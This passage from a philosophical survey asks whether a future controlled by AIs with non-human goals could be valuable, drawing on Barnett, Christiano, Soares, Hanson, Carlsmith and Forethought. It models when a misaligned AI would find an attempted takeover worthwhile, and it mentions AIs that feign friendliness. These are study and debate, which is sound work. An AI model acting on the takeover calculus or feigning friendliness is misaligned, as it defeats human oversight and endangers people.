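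They also interpret the good behaviour of existing systems differently. Christiano thinks training on human conduct could leave a trace of real kindness, and that nobody has good reason to put the chance near zero. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect such a preference to disappear once an AI starts to reflect on and modify itself. An AI that valued kindness might try to protect that value as it changed, just as the cube-loving AI described earlier refused to adopt human feelings. But this assumes the AI already has a stable preference for kindness, which is part of what they disagree about.

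Another objection is that an AI that picked up a trace of kindness from people might also pick up a trace of cruelty. Yudkowsky and Soares note that unless something made an AI favour the preferences people praise, it would care roughly as much about hell as about heaven. Christiano accepted that an AI might want things for people that they didn't want for themselves, and said he was arguing only against the idea that it would be indifferent. If cruelty is a serious possibility, an AI with a little interest in people could be worse for them than an indifferent one.

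## Could a future of AIs with different goals be valuable in itself?

An AI could make the future good by giving people what they value or leaving them room to create it. The future could also be good for the AIs themselves. If a civilization of AIs felt joy and got what it wanted, its future could be worth a lot even if no human wanted the same things. Forethought's scale allows for this, since it doesn't count replacement by morally valuable successors as extinction.

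### Happy makers of paperclips

Total utilitarians want there to be as much well-being as possible and don't mind whose it is. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argues that they have no clear reason to prefer a future shaped by AIs that share human preferences. AIs with other preferences could satisfy those instead, and their satisfaction would count as much as ours. The argument has roughly three premises:

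1. The AIs would be conscious, or would at least have preferences that matter morally.
2. It is good for a being to get what it wants, or to enjoy getting it, whatever it wants.
3. People in control of the future would not aim at well-being much more than the AIs would.

Barnett imagines conscious paperclip maximizers that enjoy making paperclips. He sees little moral difference between their goal and a person's desire for a luxury watch, because neither object matters much in itself but getting either one can make someone happy.

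Barnett supports the premise about consciousness by pointing out that many people think octopuses are conscious. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved at least twice. He also appeals to theories on which consciousness depends on how a mind processes information.

Barnett doubts that human control would do much better, because few people are total utilitarians. Most want comfort and wealth for themselves and their families. When people bring huge numbers of conscious creatures into existence, they usually do it for some other purpose, such as meat. They would also rather keep a wilderness than cover it with data centres full of happy minds. An AI that didn't care about wilderness might therefore do better by utilitarian standards.

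Barnett doesn't conclude that people should let such AIs take over. He thinks alignment work is clearly valuable for people alive today, who want to stay alive and would benefit from AIs that also wanted them to. He doubts only that it improves the very long-run future from a total utilitarian's point of view.

### How many minds, and how good their lives would be

Satisfied preferences add up to a great deal of value only if many beings have them, but an AI that made paperclips might be the only conscious mind in its future. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a commentary its human author wrote with help from language models, raises the question of whether humanity's successor must contain billions of individuals or could be one agent occupying a whole region of space. A vast mind might have a vast amount of well-being, but nobody knows how to compare that with the well-being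 of a trillion smaller minds.

A future of AIs with different goals might not contain even one contented mind. Soares imagines a time machine that takes random actions, then resets the world and tries again unless a chosen outcome has occurred. If the chosen outcome is a universe full of paperclips, the machine will eventually produce one without any planning or thought. Nobody can build this machine, but the example shows that something could steer the future very effectively without being conscious.

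*Paperclips Can't Fight Back* argues, more optimistically, that many different ultimate goals may lead a competent AI to spread intelligence through the universe while preserving individuality. This would answer the worry about numbers. But an AI that created other minds only because they were useful would have no reason to make them conscious or happy, unless that made them more useful.

The AIs in such a future might well be unhappy. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides animals' behaviour effectively, and an AI might use it to guide its workers for the same reason. A reader of Barnett's essay argued that AIs would probably spend far more time producing things than enjoying them, and that fear or stress might be useful while they worked. If so, a civilization could achieve all its goals and still contain more misery than joy.

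Even a happy civilization might be worth little if its goals were worthless. Suppose a man spends 80 contented years sorting gravel by colour and never wants to do anything else. A hedonist would say his life went very well, and a preference theorist might agree. An objective list theorist would say he missed most of what makes life worth living. On that view, a galaxy of AIs that delight in making paperclips would have little value beyond their pleasure.

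These objections don't apply to every AI civilization. AIs that had learned from human writing might want friends and discoveries as well as paperclips, which is partly why Barnett doubts that their preferences would be random. But then his conclusion depends on the AIs sharing many of our values.

### Would people create better lives on purpose?

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, replied to Barnett's essay that nearly all the value of the future will come from beings who create value deliberately. He thinks computers used to create the best possible lives could produce far more value than the same computers would as a by-product of economic activity. If so, it matters little that most people aren't utilitarians, as long as some are and can get enough resources.

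Greenblatt imagines that 10 per cent of people, weighted by wealth, want to do as much good as possible, and the other 90 per cent compete for status. The status seekers might spend their money on land on Earth or the best-looking stars. Neither requires much computing power, so the altruists could buy most of it cheaply.

Barnett replied that happiness is just as good when someone creates it for selfish reasons, so an AI that gave itself an intensely pleasant experience would add as much value as one that gave the same experience to someone else. Greenblatt answered that selfish beings have little reason to create more beings, so ten billion people looking after themselves would use the resources of a galaxy very inefficiently. Barnett, however, thought the small number of humans might count in favour of the AIs, which could be far more numerous.

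Greenblatt also doubts that AIs trying to create good experiences would agree with him about which experiences are best. He thinks their choices could easily produce a hundredth as much value, by his standards, from the same amount of computing power. The table shows how much this could matter on a linear view. It assumes that a unit of resources produces 1,000 units of value when someone uses it to create the best possible lives, and 1 unit when well-being is only a by-product:

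| Who controls the future | Average value per unit of resources |
|---|---|
| **People, with a tenth of resources going to the best lives** | 100.9 |
| **AIs that never try to create good lives** | 1 |
| **AIs that spend a tenth on lives a hundredth as good as the best** | 1.9 |
| **AIs that spend a fifth on the best lives** | 200.8 |

The AIs in the last row do better than the people, as Barnett thinks AIs might. The AIs in the row above are as generous as the people but have a different idea of a good life, and they lose about 98 per cent of the value. If value is bounded, all four futures could be close to the maximum, and the dispute would matter much less.

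Another commenter argued that humans have an advantage over AIs because we already know that some humans care about the right things. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, humans hold a thousand of them in equal shares, and yours is one of the thousand. People with your values would then control a thousandth of a human future. If AIs' values were picked at random from the million, AIs with your values would control only a millionth of an AI future on average.

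This is a fair argument against handing the future to an AI whose values nobody knows. But the real gap could be much smaller if AIs pick up many of their values from human writing. Greenblatt expects thoughtful people to move towards values like his as they reflect, and expects training to leave AIs with stranger and more specific ones. If he is wrong about how people's values would change, Barnett's argument becomes much stronger.

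### Christiano on good successors

In 2018, Christiano discussed which AIs people should be happy to see inherit the universe. He calls an AI aligned if it tries to do what people want. An unaligned AI might still be a "good successor", which he would rather put in control than accept a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If the aligned AI would bring about the best feasible future, and extinction is worth nothing, a good successor's future must be worth at least 90 per cent as much as the best one.

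Many people feel they should be glad for their AI descendants whatever they choose to do, as parents are for their children. Christiano thinks comparing AIs to companies would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe, maximizing profit or some strange remnant of that goal, and there is no obvious reason to be glad about that.

Christiano also distinguishes whether an AI's welfare matters from whether its goals are good. A conscious AI could deserve kind treatment and still want to do something terrible with the galaxies. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* notes that an AI without welfare might still be valuable, since some people value ecosystems even though ecosystems have no experiences and can't suffer. Developers will be able to make AIs that seem very sympathetic, and Christiano worries that people will then find it hard to refuse them power.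 Someone who has talked to a chatbot every night for years may be right that it has feelings, but it could still use power badly.

Christiano describes a plan, which he admits is implausible, to show that some unaligned AIs could be good successors. People would simulate a planet like Earth until it evolved an intelligent civilization slightly less mature than ours, then show its members the real world and give them control. If every civilization in the universe did this, each would give up its own world and gain another, which seems much better than each accepting a 10 per cent risk of extinction.

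A selfish civilization could spoil the arrangement by keeping its own world and also taking over someone else's. The simulators would therefore give control only to a civilization that would do the same for others. Christiano thinks the golden rule favours this exchange, since we would want the same treatment if we were in the simulation.

This plan would be extremely hard to carry out, and the simulators might struggle to tell a generous civilization from one that only pretended to be. It could also cause enormous suffering, because the simulated creatures might feel pain as real animals do. But the plan gives some reason to think that a mind's origin matters. Christiano doubts that a difference such as having planets 10 per cent smaller than ours would matter morally if aliens came from the same kind of process as we did.

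Christiano guessed that good successors could recover roughly 25 per cent of the expected value that people would lose by building unaligned AI. He thought further reflection might lower this to zero or raise it above 90 per cent. He would still much rather build an aligned AI, because people could then take their time deciding which minds to create, and hand over to a successor later if that seemed best.

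One reader objected that a good successor is just an AI that shares human values at some level, whether or not anyone designed it to. Even people who would welcome a strange and wonderful civilization would be disappointed by a boring one. Yudkowsky made much the same reply to his cosmopolitan critic. But it matters which values the AI shares, because one that shares our concern for others and our love of discovery could be a good successor even if it hated our music.

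### How Soares ranks the possibilities

Soares would also welcome strange minds, yet he expects very little from the AIs that people are likely to build. In 2022 he ranked four kinds of future, with a large drop in value at each step:

1. People build a superintelligent AI and succeed in aiming it at what they would ideally want.
2. People never build superintelligence.
3. A random alien species, with a superintelligence that serves its own values, takes over our part of the universe.
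4. People build a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

He put rough probabilities on how good these futures would be. If people never built superintelligence, he thought they would have only a 20 per cent chance of keeping control of their part of the universe. Aliens would take it with a probability of 50 per cent, and misaligned AI built by aliens with a probability of 30 per cent. The table converts his odds into percentages:

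| Outcome | People never build superintelligence | The same, if they also keep control |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong utopia:** at least 95 per cent of the potential value | 3% | 14% |
| **Weak utopia:** at least as good as glorious but merely human civilizations everywhere | 15% | 68% |
| **Pretty good:** at least as good as lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 everywhere | 21% | 3% |
| **Conscious but mediocre:** a lot of experience, and no worse than an empty universe | 15% | 7% |
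| **Unconscious and mediocre:** little or no experience | 42% | 7% |
| **Weak dystopia:** worse than an empty universe | 3% | 1% |
| **Strong dystopia:** about as bad as physically possible | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The chance of some kind of utopia is 18 per cent, and about 16 of those 18 percentage points come from futures in which people keep control. Soares therefore expects aliens to produce very few utopias. But he thinks that they would quite often produce something pretty good, and that an average alien future would be much better than an empty universe.

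Soares expects much less from a misaligned AI than from aliens, because evolution would have shaped aliens to survive and spread, as it shaped us, so they might care about their children or allies. Developers train AIs to be good at difficult tasks, which is less likely to make them care about anything similar. Soares also thinks human consciousness resulted from accidents of evolution that AI training is unlikely to repeat. He was about 90 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of random superintelligent AIs would be conscious, which implies that the chance of any particular one being conscious is at most about 11 per cent.

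Barnett's octopus example is weak evidence against this. It suggests that evolution can produce consciousness in very different animals, but not that training a machine will. But Soares's estimate relies on a theory of consciousness that he only sketches, and he calls his figures off-the-cuff guesses. It also concerns random AIs, not ones that learn from the writing of conscious people, though a machine could learn to describe feelings without having any.

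### Sharing feelings or sharing tastes

If the AIs' own lives count morally, how closely their tastes resemble ours may be a poor guide to how good their future would be. An AI that loved jazz, cathedrals and football might fill the galaxies with all three, but use unconscious machines as the musicians and players. Another might care about none of these and fill the galaxies with conscious beings who took deep pleasure in something no human could understand. A hedonist would much prefer the second future, even though the first AI has more in common with us.

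Consciousness alone isn't enough to make a future good. Soares points out that conscious aliens are likely to produce both the best and the worst of the alien futures, because conscious states can be far better or far worse than nothing. Aliens who shared our capacity for both cruelty and joy might do more harm than a machine that felt nothing. It would help much more if they also shared our concern for the welfare of others, including beings unlike themselves.

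Soares isn't even certain that consciousness is essential. He thinks people might come to value a race of crystals that had no feelings but had a weird culture, an amazing history and plenty to talk about. A hedonist would reply that all the value in conversations between people and crystals would come from the people, and that galaxies containing only crystals would be worthless.

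## Does the argument apply equally to other humans, and would sharing power help?

People also share only part of one another's values. A monk and a nightclub owner might agree about most everyday moral questions, yet each would be unhappy in the other's ideal world. If an AI with slightly wrong values would make the future nearly worthless, perhaps most humans with as much power would too. In that case, either the argument that small differences in values ruin the future is too strong, or nobody should have that much power alone.

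### Hanson's objection

Hanson wrote *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* in September 2025, after reading Yudkowsky and Soares's new book. As he understands them, they argue that knowing how a mind evolved or was trained tells us little about what it will want in new circumstances. For example, it would have been very hard to predict that natural selection would give humans a taste for ice cream. So we can't predict what today's AIs will want once they are powerful enough to kill us, and most things they could want would give them a reason to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares also think joyful minds are rare, so the AIs probably wouldn't enjoy the world they took.

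Hanson thinks this argument proves far too much, because selection and culture will also change our descendants. Suppose we divide future people into a small group and a much larger one. We can't predict what the larger group will want, so by the same reasoning we should expect it to kill the smaller one. That reasoning also implies that neither group would be happy, so the killing would hardly matter.

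Some people told Hanson that AI is different because it might change much faster. He replied that human culture changes quickly too, and that he doesn't see why calendar time should matter more than how much the creatures involved live through. But speed affects whether people can respond. Hanson suggests there might be a long period in which people react to what AIs do and reward the behaviour they like, and very fast change could cut that period short.

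Others told Hanson that human desires are less pliable than an AI's. He thinks culture makes us quite pliable, and suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares underrate its influence compared with that of DNA. Cultures have disagreed about slavery, marriage and God, but people in all of them have made friends and grieved for their dead, and an AI doesn't start with the biology behind that.

One reader compared values to the design of an engine. Most random changes to the design would ruin the engine, but an engineer who understands it can change it and keep the engine running. Similarly, people who love fun can deliberately raise children who love it too. This is a good reply if people guide how values change, but Hanson thinks past changes owed more to competition and chance than to reflection.

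The claim about prediction is also disputed. In the comments on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Falk Lieder argues that the taste for ice cream was predictable. Animals that need sugar evolve a rough way to detect it, and this also responds to anything sweeter than natural food. Developers might be able to predict similar mistakes in AI systems. Erich Grunewald replies that the same reasoning doesn't predict poetry, chess or monasticism. Another commenter quotes Maarten Boudry's comparison of AI systems to dogs, which are mostly friendly because breeders didn't let aggressive ones reproduce. Developers likewise decide which AIs to build and release, but an AI, unlike a dog, might only pretend to be friendly.

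Even if human values are bound to drift, that doesn't make AI safe. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* unkindly summarizes the opposing view as the claim that we should be fairly relaxed about machines murdering us in the next decade because we can't ensure that future humans will keep our values. Carlsmith points out that we would also have a reason to worry about our descendants if they would create a future we found worthless.

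Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because nearly everyone is glad to have their own values. Even a civilization devoted to causing suffering would be glad that nobody had stopped it from existing. A better test is whether the Greeks would have approved of us if they had understood everything we know. Aristotle defended slavery, but if good arguments would have changed his mind, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

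### Is everyone else a paperclip maximizer?

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith applies the argument to people alive today. Two utilitarians might agree that only pleasure matters but have slightly different ideas of the best kind. Each would fill the galaxies with a different experience, and if small differences are ruinous, each would see the other's future as little better than one full of paperclips. If Bob and Sally are both selfish, they could have exactly the same character and still want very different futures, because Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally.

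Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives reasons to doubt that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Even two people who became utilitarians would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if there are no moral facts to guide them, their shared human preferences are very unlikely to lead them to the same answer out of an astronomically large number of possibilities.

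They also compare reflection to a walk. Two people who start together and each walk 10 metres are still close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. If each person's views wander at random, the expected distance between them grows with the square root of time, so 100 times as much reflection takes them 10 times as far apart. But reflection may not be random. Good arguments might bring people together, just as rain that falls on opposite sides of a valley ends up in the same river.

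Taken to its limit, the argument implies that each person should trust only their present self to rule the universe. They couldn't trust other people, or even their own future self, whose values might change after they read a book or fall in love. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and doesn't think Yudkowsky does, but he thinks some of Yudkowsky's assumptions lead in this direction. Avoiding this conclusion requires either finding a relevant difference between humans and AIs or weakening the fragility claim.

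Someone with a fussy moral view could accept that most other people's ideal futures would have almost no value, even if they were wonderful to live in. But Carlsmith thinks a great many people would produce a future far better than one full of paperclips.

A calculation by Forethought suggests that accepting the conclusion is not a reason to seize as much power as possible. Suppose you have a billionth of the world's power, and the future is on track to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be if you had all of it. If you became a hundred times as powerful, the future would be worth about a millionth. Now suppose that most minds would come to agree about what is good, and that a surviving civilization would achieve a tenth of the best feasible value. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would then add about as much value as the hundredfold increase in power did in the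 first case. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a person who devoted their life to it could raise the chance of survival by more than that, so they recommend acting mainly as if minds do tend to agree.

We could trust people without trusting AIs if the two differed in a relevant way. Humans share bodies, genes and much of their upbringing, but Carlsmith says nobody has shown that this is enough to justify trusting only humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if the best futures are a very narrow target, something outside human nature would have to lead people to it, such as the strength of the arguments for one moral view. The same thing would probably lead AIs to it too.

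This is less of a problem if the target is wide. Most people have most human values and differ mainly in how they weigh them, and weighing a value differently can do much less damage than leaving it out. A ruler who preferred music to sport would probably keep both. But this difference doesn't separate all humans from all AIs. Some people don't mind the loss of novelty, and an AI that learned from human writing might have nearly every human value.

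We could also weaken the fragility claim. Carlsmith notes that if differences between people would not ruin the future, this is evidence about how much similar differences would matter in an AI. He thinks much of the trouble comes from imagining that someone takes control of everything and optimizes it as hard as possible. People with different values have always lived together, partly because courts, elections and rivals prevent any of them from ruling alone, so AI alignment may be partly a problem of balancing power.

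### Would many rulers be better than one?

Carlsmith calls the pessimistic answer multipolar value fragility. This is the claim that if many agents with values slightly different from yours intensely optimize the future, the result will be worth very little to you. It assumes that none of them has exactly your values, since an agent that did could use its share of the universe just as you would.

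One reason to doubt that sharing power would help is that agents with different goals might divide up the galaxies. One would make paperclips, another staples and another drawing pins. This future would have more variety than one with only paperclips, but it would be no better for someone who valued none of these things.

The agents might also act like a single agent. They could agree to pursue a weighted sum of their value functions, because they would all get more of what they wanted than by fighting. If none of their value functions gives any weight to friendship, the sum doesn't either, and friendship is no safer than it was under one ruler. Carlsmith says it takes evidence, not just theory, to show that real agents would merge their goals like this.

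On the other hand, rivals might stop each agent from optimizing to the extreme. An agent that could have got 99.9999 per cent of what it wanted might have to settle for 90 per cent. Carlsmith can't think of a convincing example, since an agent with rivals still does the best it can with the options it has. Agents that have to live together might also create something healthier than any of them would have built alone, as species do in an ecosystem. He finds this worth exploring but doesn't yet see why the result would be better for someone whose values none of the agents shared.

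A reader of *An even deeper atheism* argued that powerful newcomers with different values needn't make us worse off. If there were 800 million people instead of 8 billion, you would have ten times the share of the world's power, but your life probably wouldn't be better, because other people make and discover things that benefit you. The reader accepted that AIs could be different if they were warlike or united against humans. Another of Carlsmith's readers doubted that AIs would unite, since clever people could also gang up on everyone else but don't think of themselves as a group with common interests.

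These are good reasons not to treat all AIs as one opponent, but AIs at peace with one another may still have no use for people. Carlsmith notes that if humans have nothing to trade and cannot defend themselves, the AIs may leave them out of any agreement.

Sharing power might also make AIs less likely to seize it. Value fragility applies to AIs too, so an AI that wants paperclips may see a human future as worthless. Suppose it values complete control at 1 and a failed takeover at 0. If it also values a future that humans control at 0, a takeover is worth attempting at any chance of success. If people can credibly promise it a share that it values at 0.3, a takeover is worth attempting only if the chance of success is above 30 per cent. An AI whose goals need few resources might value even a small share at 0.99.

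In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines a group of people who are kind, obey the law and spend their spare money on paperclips. A liberal society would tolerate them. Then the group becomes richer than everyone else by honest means and settles most of the galaxies. Nobody dies, and everyone else has plenty of room, but nearly all the universe becomes paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, though very different from murder. Tolerance can protect people from one another, but the future will contain much love or beauty only if someone with enough resources wants them.

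### How people with different values could trade

People who want different things can often both gain by making a deal. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) compares this to two children who swap packed lunches because each prefers the other's. In an example from the EA Forum, Greg cares most about animals and Paul cares most about poverty. If Paul gives up meat and Greg gives money to the poor in return, both think the world has improved.

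Forethought applies the idea to a case where most people want a common-sense utopia and a small group wants as much well-being as possible. The majority could get the Milky Way, and the small group could get all the other galaxies within reach. Each would get nearly everything it hoped for, because the majority has little use for distant galaxies.

Two groups that want the same resources can sometimes share them too. Suppose one cares only about bliss and the other only about wisdom, and each controls 50 of 100 planets. They could use their planets separately, or they could fill all 100 with people who are 90 per cent as blissful and 90 per cent as wise as possible. The last column of the table scores the result for an outsider who thinks neither good is worth anything without the other, and so multiplies the two scores on each planet:

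| Arrangement | Bliss group | Wisdom group | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The bliss group rules alone** | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **Each group uses its own planets** | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| **They share all the planets** | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The outsider does well from the deal although neither group shares the outsider's values. This is one way several AIs that each lack something important could together produce a much better future than any of them would alone. It works only if they lack different things and make something that combines their goals. If the outsider also thought freedom was essential, and neither group cared about it, the shared planets might still be worth nothing.

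Combining goals also has limited benefits when value is linear. Two groups with equal resources can at most double what they get, and a hundred groups would need to find something nearly ideal for all of them. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, also from Forethought (2026), describes a deal that can bring much larger gains. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy. They would all like the universe to contain flourishing civilizations, but each values a galaxy of copies of themselves 1,000 times as much. If they act separately, each makes copies and gets 1,000 units of value. If they all build civilizations instead, each gets a million.

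This favours sharing power widely. A single owner of the million galaxies would make only copies, and so would 500 people with a galaxy each, because even together they couldn't build enough civilizations to make up for the lost copies. But each of the million owners would do even better by making copies while everyone else built civilizations. Forethought thinks voluntary contracts may not solve this problem even with very advanced technology, so a government might have to tax people to pay for what they all want. Sharing power also helps only if the shared goal is worth having. A million AIs that all slightly valued paperclips could make the same kind of deal to produce paperclips.

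### What could defeat a deal

People with similar values may have less to offer each other than people with very different ones. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie and Bob can't worship both gods at once, so each could probably make a better deal with Claudia. An AI with almost human values might similarly be hard to bargain with, because it would want the same galaxies as people for slightly different purposes.

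Threats could do much more damage. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob pays her. Forethought calculates the value of an otherwise perfect future in which 1 per cent of all resources go to carrying out threats of the worst kind. If good and bad things count equally, the value falls only from 1 to 0.98 (0.99 of good minus 0.01 of bad). If bad things count 100 times as much, it falls to −0.01, which is worse than extinction. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried one out.

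The table gives MacAskill and Moorhouse's judgement of whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future, provided that some people who hold the right view have resources to trade:

| Correct moral view | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounded, joint aggregation, bad things not much weightier** | Likely | Likely |
| **Bounded, joint aggregation, bad things much weightier** | Unlikely | Likely |
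| **Bounded, separate aggregation** | Unlikely | Likely |
| **Linear** | Unlikely, unless one use of resources suits several views | Unlikely, with the same exception |

MacAskill used to think that the expected value of the future, if humanity survived, was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent, partly because of the possibility of trade. These figures are his personal judgement and reflect his doubts about easygoing moral views.

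Laws could also prevent good trades. A majority might ban something that a minority values highly, as many countries now ban psychedelic drugs. A deal made early could satisfy more people than one made late, because people who still have unmet needs may gladly give up distant galaxies for a comfortable life, but once they are rich they may want the galaxies as well.

Trade can't do much for values that nobody with power holds, so dividing power protects much less against a mistake that every ruler shares than against one ruler's mistakes. Suppose ten AIs control the future, and each has a 50 per cent chance of caring about some essential good. If those chances are independent, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one AI will care about it. But if developers train all ten on the same data with the same methods, the AIs may all have the same gap, and that chance could be as low as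 50 per cent.
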